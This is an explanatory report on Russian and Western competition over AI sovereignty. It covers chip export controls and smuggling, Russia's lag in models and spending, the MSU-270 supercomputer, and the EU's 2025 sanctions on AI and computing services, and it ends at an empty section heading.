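# Competition between Western states and Russia over AI capability and data sovereignty

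## What are Western states and Russia competing over?

Western states and Russia compete for the economic and military power that artificial intelligence (AI) brings, and for control over the technology. Each side wants AI that a rival cannot switch off, monitor or steer. The United States and China lead in AI, as Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) noted, so Russia is trying to catch up. Its best-known language models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex.

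"Western states" here mainly means the United States, the European Union (EU) and its members, and the United Kingdom. They coordinate many of their sanctions on Russia, but they do not act as one on AI. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that the EU relies on American cloud providers, and that the European Commission wants public and private investment to reduce the EU's dependence on outsiders for cloud services and AI. A European government that wants more control over its AI is therefore often trying to rely less on an ally. The United States is home to the big suppliers and leaves most of the work on AI to private firms. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and makes its own AI policy.

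### Models, weights and who can turn them off

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can be adapted to many tasks. Language models such as GigaChat and those behind ChatGPT are examples. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and whoever holds them can run the model. Training and running it both take compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

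Much of the political dispute is about where a model's weights are stored. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The supplier can close an account or alter the model, and whatever customers type passes through its machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* treats the difference between the two as fundamental, because a supplier can disconnect a cloud service but nobody can switch off weights that a user has already copied. The user still needs chips to run them, and the developer may not publish the next version.

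### Control over data and control over AI

Data sovereignty is the claim that data are subject to the law and control of a particular state. It differs from data localisation, which is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. Singh and Sengupta separate the two because, under localisation, a foreign company can still access and manage the data it stores locally. For example, a hospital might follow a localisation law by keeping its records on a server in its own capital, while the foreign firm that runs the server is subject to a foreign court. In Singh and Sengupta's sense, data sovereignty also requires control of the equipment and software. They cite GAIA-X, a European project for trusted data and cloud infrastructure, as an attempt to achieve this.

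AI sovereignty is broader still. Clancy and Naugle (2026) define it in *AI Sovereignty* as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Singh and Sengupta divide it into data, compute, models and norms. They use "norms" to mean the rules and values that govern AI, including how far a model reflects local languages and cultural priorities.

Both papers treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, and Singh and Sengupta put this into a formula. Each of the four parts gets a score between 0 and 1, which rises with spending, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Sovereignty is a weighted sum of the scores:

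S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

D, C, M and N stand for data, compute, models and norms. The weights w add up to 1 and express what a government cares about most. The score for models contains an extra term:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, with a ceiling of 1

Here x is direct spending on models, a is how well the country turns money into capacity, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Since the last term multiplies D by C, a country with plenty of data and few chips gets little from that term, and most of its capacity has to come from direct spending.

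The same government must also choose how open to be. Openness, O, runs from 0 for a country that shuns foreign models, clouds and research to 1 for one that is fully tied into them. Its benefits, g·ln(1 + kO), taper off as it grows, while the cost of exposure, pO, keeps rising at the same rate. A government does best by opening up until one more step would cost as much as it brings in. Solving for that point gives:

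O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

In the model, α is the weight a state gives to sovereignty relative to openness, and λ is its sensitivity to risk. If either rises, the best level of openness falls, and at high enough values it reaches zero. A state that expects its suppliers to leave has good reason to raise both. The model helps to explain why two governments with similar technology might choose differently. It cannot be used to determine how far Russia ought to close itself off, because Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, chose some of the functions for simplicity and applied the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

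Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, propose measuring sovereignty with two fractions: the share of a country's AI compute that is its own, and the share of the advanced models it uses that it can supply itself, measured for each generation of the technology. A country with a single small data centre of its own would get the maximum score on compute, so a high score doesn't mean a country is powerful. They measure national power separately, by total compute and the number of frontier models. Russia wants both sovereignty and power, and its policies sometimes trade one for the other.

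### Replacing Western software, 2014–2022

Russia's pursuit of digital independence began with ordinary software. In 2014 Russian customers were spending around 300 billion roubles a year on IT infrastructure, and roughly 90% of it went to foreign vendors, according to The Russia Program. Foreign products accounted for 64% of all software spending. That year Russia annexed Crimea, Western governments imposed sanctions, and the Russian government had to confront its banks' and ministries' dependence on software from countries that increasingly saw Russia as an adversary.

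Russia responded with import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with domestic ones. In April 2015 the communications ministry approved a plan for software. According to the plan, the foreign share was above 50% in virtually every category except search and antivirus, where Yandex and Kaspersky Lab were strong. A law passed that June created a register of Russian software, which opened in early 2016. A product qualified only if its owner was no more than 50% foreign-owned and licence payments abroad did not exceed 30% of revenue. State bodies generally had to buy from the register if it contained a suitable product.

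The rules set conditions on ownership and payments but did not limit open-source code, which carries no licence fee, so a company could put a Russian name on a largely foreign product and qualify. Private firms had little reason to care about the register until January 2021, when a sales-tax exemption became conditional on being in it. Registrations had already jumped in 2020, and The Russia Program attributes this to companies rearranging their legal structures rather than writing new code. Even the ministry for digital development stayed on Microsoft Teams until 2021. Its move to a Russian messenger cost 487.7 million roubles, more than any other IT substitution project that year.

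After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP left the country. In March, a decree extended the ban on buying foreign software, which had applied to state agencies, to operators of "critical information infrastructure". These include private companies in health, finance, energy and transport, many of which had never planned for the change. In a 2024 study by the Russian firm K2 Cyber Security, 30% of companies said that import substitution had in practice meant switching from Western software to Chinese. The Russia Program concludes that the policy shifted Russia's dependence without ending it. That conclusion suits its argument that Washington should keep American open-weight models available to Russian civilians, but the K2 figure also supports the conclusion.

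### What Putin wanted from AI in 2017 and in 2026

In his most famous remark on AI, made on 1 September 2017 in a televised lesson for the start of the school year, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Many outlets took this as a declaration of intent. But Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reports that Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and said that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology.

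In October 2019, Putin issued a decree approving Russia's first national AI strategy, which runs to 2030. According to HSE, a Moscow university whose researchers take part in the state's AI programme, the strategy's primary goals include supporting research and development, and Putin wants Russia to lead the world in both creating and using AI.

Large language models changed what a strategy had to cover. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Putin promised a "much more ambitious" version of Russia's AI strategy. The international politics outlet GZERO Media reported that it would fund supercomputers and education and focus on generative AI, which produces text and images. A February 2024 decree revised the strategy. The 2023 speech also included a complaint absent from Putin's 2017 remarks. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he argued that systems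 trained only on English-language data can behave as though Russian science, music and literature did not exist, and he called Western dominance of the Russian market dangerous and unacceptable.

By November 2025 this had become a doctrine. "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," Putin told Sber's annual AI Journey conference that month (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*). He called for a full range of Russian generative models, with Russian specialists supervising every stage from training to final tests. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reported plans for a national task force to coordinate the work, data centres with small nuclear power stations nearby, and an AI contribution to gross domestic product of more than 11 trillion roubles (about $137 billion) by 2030. Bryanski added that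 Russia lags the United States and China, and that sanctions on chips have hampered its efforts to expand compute.

At a Kremlin meeting on 10 April 2026, Putin announced a commission to draw up AI strategy and coordinate the work, according to *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026). *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), a short report by the minor Russian outlet www1.ru, says Putin demanded that Russia carry out the whole cycle of developing and training foundation models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries. Russia's 2026 AI law also addresses how much foreign material a Russian model may contain.

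In his latest statement, made on 26 November 2026, again at AI Journey, Putin returned to his 2017 remark. He said the situation had changed fundamentally and that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable development, according to Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. Getting people and autonomous systems to work together also matters, in the summary by the Russian business outlet RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). Putin proposed updating the national strategy to run to 2036, asked the government for measures to speed up the use of Russian models, and wanted every mobile operating system to let users choose among models, including Russian ones.

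In 2017, Russia wanted to lead in AI and feared that someone else would monopolize it. By 2026 it was worried about dependence instead and placed less value on leadership. This view is convenient for a country that trails, because a decent domestic model may be enough if having the best one does not decide the contest. But the speech also gave some reasons for it: advanced models keep getting more expensive, electricity is short, and nobody can promise that the investments will pay off.

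Clancy and Naugle, by contrast, compare AI with air power. They argue that a fleet of mostly fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, and that the older side fares worse as the gap between generations widens. If AI works the same way, being several generations behind is a serious weakness however sovereign the models are. Neither their model, which is qualitative, nor Putin's speech settles the question. The change of view is also less complete than it looks, because only a year earlier, in TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*, Putin described entire countries competing to have their own foundation models.

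### Being cut off, spied on and influenced

These statements express three fears, and Western governments have versions of each. The plainest is the fear of being cut off. In the 2026 speech, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026), Putin said Russia must not end up again in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working. He explained that at a certain moment "our partners simply left". The suppliers that could cut off the EU are mostly American. The United States is less exposed than the EU in models but not in hardware, because Taiwan and South Korea manufacture most of the advanced chips that American firms design.

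The fear of spying is about what a foreign supplier can see or do while its service is running normally. RIA Novosti quotes Putin warning that outsiders may start to use a program "covertly and in their own interests", which he called no less dangerous than a shutdown. Bryanski had reported the rule that follows from this concern, that only Russian models be used for national security and intelligence work so that data do not leave the country. European interest in data sovereignty comes from a similar concern, because a local server gives little protection if a foreign company administers it.

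The fear of influence is about what a model tells its users. According to Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), Putin said in the 2026 speech that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly suggests" those values to millions of people and shapes their minds. The proposed remedies were to digitise more Russian cultural and scientific material for training, and to keep the safety, quality and behaviour of sovereign models under Russian control. Drawing on political theory, Singh and Sengupta ask a related question, whether AI that a country builds at home is sovereign if its data is full of other countries' norms.

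Open weights address some of these fears but not others. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own closed network does not have to worry about a supplier closing its account, and its data can stay on site. But moving a model to a server in Moscow or Paris does not change the values its developer trained into it. The Russia Program notes that the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company popular with Russian developers, follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics.

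## How far behind is Russia, and how much of the gap do chip controls explain?

Russia is years behind the United States and China in AI. Its models score worse, its companies spend a small fraction of what American ones do, and many of its researchers have left. Western export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods to a country or require a license for it, explain much of Russia's shortage of advanced chips. They explain less of the gap in money and research, part of which existed before the controls.

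### Test scores, spending and people

On the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a website where users rate the answers of competing models, the best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The ranking comes from a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished as *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. This is a poor result, because Russian developers ought to do best in Russian. But the ranking reflects what users like, so it is a weak guide to performance in programming or science.

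Developers' own scores are harder to trust. In *Import AI 417*, Clark (2025) noted that GigaChat's open-weight models scored well below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The closed GigaChat models did far better, with 0.87 on the programming test HumanEval against 0.378 for an open one, but Clark found the jump dubious. Sber has since released a much larger model, GigaChat Ultra Preview, and says it beats China's DeepSeek V3.1 on some specialised tests. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, found that GigaChat failed fairly basic tasks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts Russia's overall lag at three to five years.

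The gap in spending is easier to measure. According to bne IntelliNews, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected capital expenditure of $635–665 billion in 2026, and perhaps as much as $725 billion, while all Russian companies together had $1.5–2.5 billion for AI hardware. The American total is about 250 to 480 times the Russian one. It also includes buildings and some equipment unrelated to AI, so the true ratio is lower, but no plausible correction would bring the two totals close.

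Estimates of Russia's data-centre capacity conflict. bne IntelliNews gives 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, about the same as one American site, the xAI campus outside Memphis, which runs at 1.3 gigawatts. The Russia Program gives 2.6 gigawatts as of April 2024. The difference may come from definitions rather than growth, since the higher figure is older. The Russia Program counts grid-connected capacity, which is usually more than the machines draw, and leaves out only *unregistered* cryptocurrency mining, so its figure may include registered mining farms. bne IntelliNews does not define its range.

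Neither figure measures AI capacity. Much of the demand for Russian servers comes from data localisation and laws that make telecoms operators store internet traffic, as The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* explains. Comparing all of Russia's data centres with a campus that xAI built for AI therefore makes Russia look stronger than it is.

Russia spent about 0.94% of its gross domestic product on research and development in 2023, against 2.6% in China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The World Intellectual Property Organization ranks Russia 28th for human capital and research but only 62nd for knowledge and technology outputs, which suggests that Russia trains capable people but gets relatively little from their work. Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and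 did not return. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russian technology and now runs a company in Prague, told the Wall Street Journal that 70–80% of the most talented AI workers had left, but this is her own estimate and there is no official count to check it against.

### What Stanford's ranking measures

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, from Stanford University (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known attempt to combine such measures. It ranks countries on research, talent, investment, infrastructure and policy, using indicators that run through 2024. Both To Vima and the Atlantic Council report that Russia came 28th out of 36. Some accounts put it 29th, but a difference of one place means little in such a broad index.

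The ranking is good evidence that Russia's AI sector is broadly weak, because one bad indicator could not put a country 28th. It doesn't show how many years behind Russia is, since ranks give only the order of countries, not the distance between them. It probably also misses secret work, so a state that hides its supercomputers and spends through its military will look weaker in public data than it is. Stanford plans to update the tool by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

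### How the chip controls work

Companies train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, such as the H100 and H200, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of ordinary and advanced chips to Russia and Belarus immediately after the February 2022 invasion. That October, it added rules on advanced computing chips that were aimed mainly at China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, under these rules, China can still routinely buy older, less capable chips, whereas most sales to Russia are prohibited or need a licence that the US government often refuses.

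The American ban also covers some goods that other countries make with US equipment, software or designs. If a Moscow company orders a processor from a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines to make it, US law can forbid the sale even though the chip never enters the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan soon introduced their own bans. The Russia Program reports that Taiwan's rules, from June 2022, cover processors with a clock speed above 25 megahertz or an arithmetic unit wider than 32 bits. Desktop computers reached 25 megahertz around 1990, so the rules effectively ban every modern processor.

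These rules cut off Russia's own designs as well as foreign ones. TSMC made both of Russia's domestic processor families, Elbrus from MCST and Baikal from Baikal Electronics. It stopped deliveries after the invasion, leaving more than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors stranded in Taiwan. Baikal Electronics froze production of its server chip. Moving a chip design to another factory requires an almost complete redesign. The Russian government considered the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling to risk American sanctions.

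Russia cannot make these chips at home either. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology. Russian factories worked at 65 nanometres in 2024, about fifteen years behind the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Russia hopes to reach 28 nanometres by 2030, while American chipmakers are already moving to 2 nanometres.

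Losing the Elbrus and Baikal processors did more harm to Russia's technological independence than to its AI. Both are general-purpose chips, and nobody would train a large language model on them. Russia's "domestic" servers now run on Intel and AMD processors, which The Insider traced to shell companies in Hong Kong. Baikal's AI chips are not due until about 2029–2030.

There is no sign that Washington eased these rules for Russia in 2026. In May, Reuters (2026) reported that sanctions were still blocking Russia's access to advanced hardware. Gerut reported the same month that enforcement was growing. Congress had given the bureau an extra $44 million, and the Trump administration was asking for 1,077 positions, which would double the export-control workforce. A lawyer told Gerut that the top priority was anything connected to China. Washington has been more flexible with China, and Nvidia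 was starting up production of H200s for Chinese customers. This could help Russia indirectly, since most of its imported chips already come through China and Hong Kong.

### Did Russia's imports really collapse?

The most widely quoted figure on the controls comes from a Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, which found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. Over the same period, the share that came from China and Hong Kong rose from 22% to 92%. The analysis therefore included a good deal of rerouted trade, though the Atlantic Council cautions that it missed some shipments through third countries.

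How much it missed is hard to say, because records of chip imports can be badly wrong. Russian customs figures reported by the technology site TechSpot show imports of Intel and AMD processors falling from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024. Yet Rikor, a Russian manufacturer, said it bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, about 30% more than the year before. If Rikor is right, it alone obtained over three times as many as customs recorded for the entire country. The 84% figure is unlikely to be wrong by as much, because ordinary processors are smaller, cheaper and more plentiful than AI chips, but it is still only an estimate of recorded trade.

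Russian customs data for 2025 are less reliable. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that about 180 categories of high-tech goods, including integrated circuits and computer equipment, dropped to zero in the customs database at the same moment. Tax records show that the companies that specialised in importing these goods kept trading. Their turnover did not reappear under another heading, as it would have if they had merely relabelled their chips. The Insider concludes that the authorities are hiding the trade to protect suppliers from sanctions. The 84% figure is unaffected because it covers 2024, but an empty line in the later Russian data is not evidence that the controls are working.

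The same doubt applies to a broader statistic. Russia's trade minister said that parallel imports, goods that arrive without the trademark owner's permission, fell by 45% to $20.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). The figure is based on customs data and covers all parallel imports, including iPhones.

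Citing Novaya Gazeta, bne IntelliNews reports a much steeper fall for 2026, with grey imports of AI servers (restricted goods that intermediaries bring in through third countries) dropping from thousands in 2024 to dozens. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is common, that is a drop from at least 16,000 chips to a few hundred. No second source confirms this, and some evidence points the other way. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled a server with room for up to 20 H200s, which suggests it expected some customers to be able to get the chips. Russian companies also used 507% more GPU time in the cloud in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). But that growth could come from chips already in the country, and the most widely used card among the companies surveyed was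 Nvidia's A4000, a modest workstation model.

bne IntelliNews adds that Nvidia can now work out from network delays which country a chip is in, and can block those in Russia. Nvidia's own statements contradict the second part. The company does offer monitoring software, but NVIDIA describes it as opt-in, and the customer has to install it. The version now on sale covers only machines that an operator has enrolled, according to NVIDIA's developer site, so a company with smuggled chips can simply not enrol them. In a statement quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), Nvidia said that nobody can disable its GPUs remotely and that "there is no kill switch". Nvidia has an obvious commercial reason to say so, but bne IntelliNews gives no example of a chip that was blocked.

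RFE/RL (2025) reported that Nvidia does not honour warranties on chips that reached Russia through intermediaries, so a burnt-out GPU is a total loss. Kazakhstan, one of the transit countries, cannot obtain chips quickly or in large numbers anyway.

Smuggling has supplied Russia's weapons better than its data centres, because a missile can work with a handful of smuggled parts, while a training cluster needs hundreds or thousands of matching GPUs, fast links between them and engineers who can keep it running. Ukrainian investigators found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them of US origin, according to Gerut. Many of these are cheap chips also used in cars and household goods, and Russia's military intelligence service helps procure sanctioned goods, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *GRU involvement in importing dual-use goods*.

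### A supercomputer made of "Solar Peak" parts

Moscow State University's MSU-270 supercomputer is the best-documented case of a Russian institution getting around chip controls for AI. The university announced it in late August 2023 and planned to use it for work including Russian-language models similar to ChatGPT.

Most of what is publicly known about its origins comes from *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024), an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant. The government first allocated money in December 2021, two months before the invasion, and added more in March 2022. The university then held two tenders, and the Russian company Argo Technology East was the only bidder in both. Together the contracts were worth about 2.8 billion roubles, or $25–28 million.

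The procurement papers list every component under the brand Solar Peak, which does not exist on the world market. T-invariant found the same brand in Argo's customs-union declarations, alongside the name of the supplier, a Hong Kong company that also sells equipment on AliExpress. When T-invariant compared the specifications in the tender with real products, the switches matched Huawei's and the rest matched Nvidia's. This is strong circumstantial evidence, though neither Nvidia nor the supplier answered T-invariant's questions.

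The university's rector said that the machine, at 400 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), might be the second or third most powerful in the world. That comparison is wrong because the figure is in "AI petaflops", which count much faster and less precise calculations than the 64-bit arithmetic that TOP500, the standard world ranking, measures. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* points out that the machine's 64-bit performance would be far lower. It reportedly has only around 100 GPUs. The university never submitted it to TOP500, and the Russian equivalent, which the university ran, suspended publication after the invasion.

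A hundred GPUs at roughly $30,000 each, a common price for an H100, would have cost about $3 million. Unless the reported number of GPUs is too low, the other $22–25 million went on networks, storage, other equipment and intermediaries, in unknown proportions.

The university also had to manage without the chipmakers' support. Before 2022, a Russian team building a supercomputer could spend days on the phone with Intel's or Nvidia's engineers until a fault was fixed. An engineer familiar with Nvidia's rules told T-invariant that a buyer without such support loses 20–30% of a machine's performance. Secrecy also restricts who can use the new machine. Any Russian institute could apply for time on the university's older supercomputers, but MSU-270 is reserved for selected groups at the university. Two years later, T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* cited sources who said that even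 the university's own computing centre had no access. Russia did get a working AI machine despite the controls, but it is small and few Russian scientists can use it.

### What it takes to train a competitive model

A simple rule gives the amount of computation needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count toward this total.

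Take a model with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3. The rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of the H100's theoretical peak at 16-bit precision, a thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and finish in about 96 days. Losing 20–30% of that speed for lack of technical support would extend this to between 120 and 138 days.

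| Number of chips | Time for the same run | A machine of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 years | MSU-270 |
| 1,000 | 96 days | Fifty full Delta servers |
| 10,000 | 10 days | Equinox (United States) |
| 100,000 | 1 day | Solstice (United States) |

Equinox and Solstice are research supercomputers planned with Nvidia, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. In the table, all chips count as equal and doubling their number halves the time. Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, but the American machines will use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are much faster than the H100.

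Leading companies rarely publish how many operations they used to train their newest models, so the example can't be compared directly with a current frontier run, but the size of the machines gives some idea. At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips would perform 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 96 days, a hundred times as many as in the example. A thousand chips would need 26 years to perform that many.

The arithmetic also casts doubt on The Russia Program's statement that Russian companies can adapt existing models but cannot train large ones from scratch. A determined smuggler could obtain a thousand GPUs, and Sber says it trained GigaChat Ultra Preview from scratch. That model has 36 billion active parameters, almost the same number as in the example. The controls make such a project slow, expensive and hard to repeat. A developer also needs chips to run many experiments before the final training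 run, and to answer users' questions afterwards.

### Would Russia catch up if it could buy chips?

If the controls disappeared and Russian companies spent their whole 2026 hardware budget of $1.5–2.5 billion on GPUs at $30,000 each, they could buy between 50,000 and 83,000, with nothing left for servers. That is hundreds of times the size of MSU-270, and enough to train a model like the one in the example in a few days. But Microsoft alone bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024, according to RFE/RL. Without the controls, Russia could probably build a respectable second-tier AI industry, but it would still be far behind the leaders because it lacks the money.

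Investors have done little to fill that gap. Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million of venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Sanctions are partly to blame because they cut Russian firms off from foreign capital. The war also uses state money that could otherwise go to AI.

Electricity is mostly a local constraint. Utilities in the Moscow region, where most of the developers are, have been refusing to connect new data centres, and The Russia Program reports that finding land for a 60-megawatt site in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years. Russia as a whole has enough power, since even the higher estimate of data-centre capacity is only about 1% of what its power stations can generate. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs needs about 1.5 megawatts with cooling. A weak grid would therefore hold back a Russian rival to the Memphis campus, but it does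 not explain why Russia has so few clusters of even modest size.

The main alternative to the chip explanation is that Russia's institutions are at fault. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev points out that Russia's research spending as a share of the economy has barely changed since 2010, long before the controls. Kiselev revives an argument that Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, made in St Petersburg in 2016 that Russians are good at inventing things but bad at turning them into businesses, because property rights are weak, courts are not independent and politics is not competitive. Kiselev's main example is Nebius, a Dutch-based company set up by the founder of Yandex, which has a multibillion-dollar contract to supply AI computing power to Microsoft. Kiselev thinks no company in Russia could have won that contract, even without sanctions,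 because global corporations don't want Russian state agencies looking at their clients' data.

Nebius's success fits either explanation, because it can also buy Nvidia chips and a company in Moscow cannot. The flat research spending is better evidence for Kiselev, because it began twelve years before the controls and so cannot have been caused by them. Emigration is harder to assign to one side. The 2022 wave followed the invasion and coincided with the controls, but the controls did not cause it, and the engineers who left would not necessarily return if Nvidia resumed sales.

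China has also been under American controls on advanced chips since October 2022, yet its developers have produced some of the world's best open-weight models. Part of the reason is smuggling on a scale that Russia has never approached. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had illegally obtained computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This was about a third of China's total, and the rest came from legal purchases and Chinese factories. Russia faces stricter rules, has no comparable factories and has far less money to pay smugglers. The controls have hurt Russia more than China largely because Russia was weaker to begin with.

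## Can a foreign supplier switch off a country's AI?

A foreign supplier can switch off a hosted model, and its government can order it to do so, but neither can switch off a copy that a customer already runs on its own machines. Russia first faced this problem with business software in 2022, and the EU has since added AI to its sanctions. US allies faced it in June 2026, when an order from Washington took two leading models offline for almost three weeks.

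### What stopped working in 2022

Oracle suspended its operations in Russia on 2 March 2022, six days after the full-scale invasion began. SAP, a German maker of business-management software, announced the same day that it would stop selling there, and Microsoft halted new sales two days later. Customers who ran the programs on their own computers noticed little at first. Windows still started, and a factory could still track orders and stock in SAP. But it could no longer buy more licences or count on technical support or security fixes.

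Cloud customers were more exposed when foreign suppliers withdrew. In April 2022, SAP said it would shut down its cloud business in Russia. Customers not under sanctions could ask SAP to return their data, delete it or move it to a data centre abroad. Microsoft kept serving many Russian companies for two more years, then told them in March 2024 that it would suspend dozens of cloud products.

The companies mostly acted before the law required it. According to the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), the official guidance on which services people and companies in the EU may sell to Russia, the EU's ban on IT consultancy dates from October 2022 and its ban on software for business management and industrial design from December 2023. Suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts for that software, which is probably why Microsoft acted when it did.

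EU law still allows some kinds of support. A European company may not maintain software for a Russian organisation, but automatic updates to off-the-shelf programs don't count as IT consultancy, because they involve no advice or assistance to the customer. The supplier can therefore decide whether a Russian customer keeps getting updates, as long as the program isn't covered by the ban on business and design software.

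An AI cut-off would probably be more severe than the departure of Western software suppliers from Russia in 2022. A language model is far behind current ones after five years, even though an accounting program of that age can still do the accounts. Companies also sell most leading models only as hosted services, so customers have nothing left to run when their accounts close.

### The EU ban on AI services

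The EU adopted its 19th package of sanctions on Russia on 23 October 2025. The package restricts the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russian organisations and extends similar limits to Belarus, according to *19th package of sanctions against Russia* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025) changed Article 5n of the EU's main law on trade sanctions against Russia. The new wording forbids "artificial intelligence services consisting of access to models", as well as access to platforms for training, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a customer's own data) and running them. A separate point covers high-performance and quantum computing. Both bans took effect on 25 November 2025.

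In January 2026 the European Commission explained what this means in practice. A European company may not let a Russian bank query a language model on the company's servers, or use models there that generate images, translate, transcribe speech or write code. It also may not give the bank a platform for fine-tuning a model, host a model the bank has trained, or rent out GPUs to it, whether as virtual machines, whole servers or time on a supercomputer. The rental ban closes a gap in the chip controls, because a Russian developer who could not buy an H100 might otherwise have rented one in a European data centre without importing any hardware.

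Ordinary cloud hosting for private Russian companies is generally still legal, but European suppliers need prior authorisation to provide the Russian government with almost any service that the EU has not already banned.

Whether a customer can buy access to a hosted model depends on its legal status more than on its nationality:

| Customer | May a European company sell it access to a hosted model? |
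|---|---|
| The Russian government or an organisation established in Russia | No, unless an exception applies |
| A foreign branch of a Russian company | No, because a branch is legally part of the company |
| A subsidiary incorporated outside Russia | Yes, unless the service is really for the Russian parent |
| A Russian company that a firm from the EU or a listed partner country owns or controls | Only with authorisation, and only for that company's own use |
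| A private person in Russia | Yes, Article 5n does not forbid it |

A programmer in Kazan may therefore pay for a European chatbot to use at home. If the programmer uses it at work, a Russian company benefits, and a supplier that knowingly takes part in such an arrangement breaks the rule against circumvention. It would be hard to prove what a supplier knew about one personal account.

The ban applies to EU citizens wherever they are and to every company established in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American cloud providers. A Spanish engineer employed by a Moscow company may not provide it with these services. The ban exempts EU citizens who have lived in Russia since before 24 February 2022 and work for companies with Western owners.

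Most of the other exceptions require a permit. The supplier applies to a national authority, which has to judge each case separately. A German permit is not valid in France. The permitted grounds include humanitarian work, groups that promote democracy or human rights in Russia, civil nuclear energy, telecommunications, and systems critical to health and safety. Authorities can also approve services that Russians strictly need in order to contribute to international open-source projects.

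The exemption for medical emergencies and natural disasters covers satellite images and engineering services but not AI. If a Russian hospital wanted to use a European model during an epidemic, the supplier would first have to get a permit on humanitarian or safety grounds.

The ban does not clearly apply to open weights. The Commission explains "access to models" as a provider hosting a model for a customer, and a Russian company that downloads weights from a European developer's public page is not using a host. Article 5n also forbids European companies to license intellectual property connected with the banned business and design software, but it has no matching clause for AI models. A developer that helped the Russian company install or adapt the model would find it much harder to argue that the ban did not apply.

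The AI ban probably had little immediate effect on Russia, because the strongest hosted models are American and their makers already refused Russian customers. The ban on renting GPUs may have had more effect, but it is unclear how many Russian companies were renting them in Europe.

### The ban on cybersecurity services

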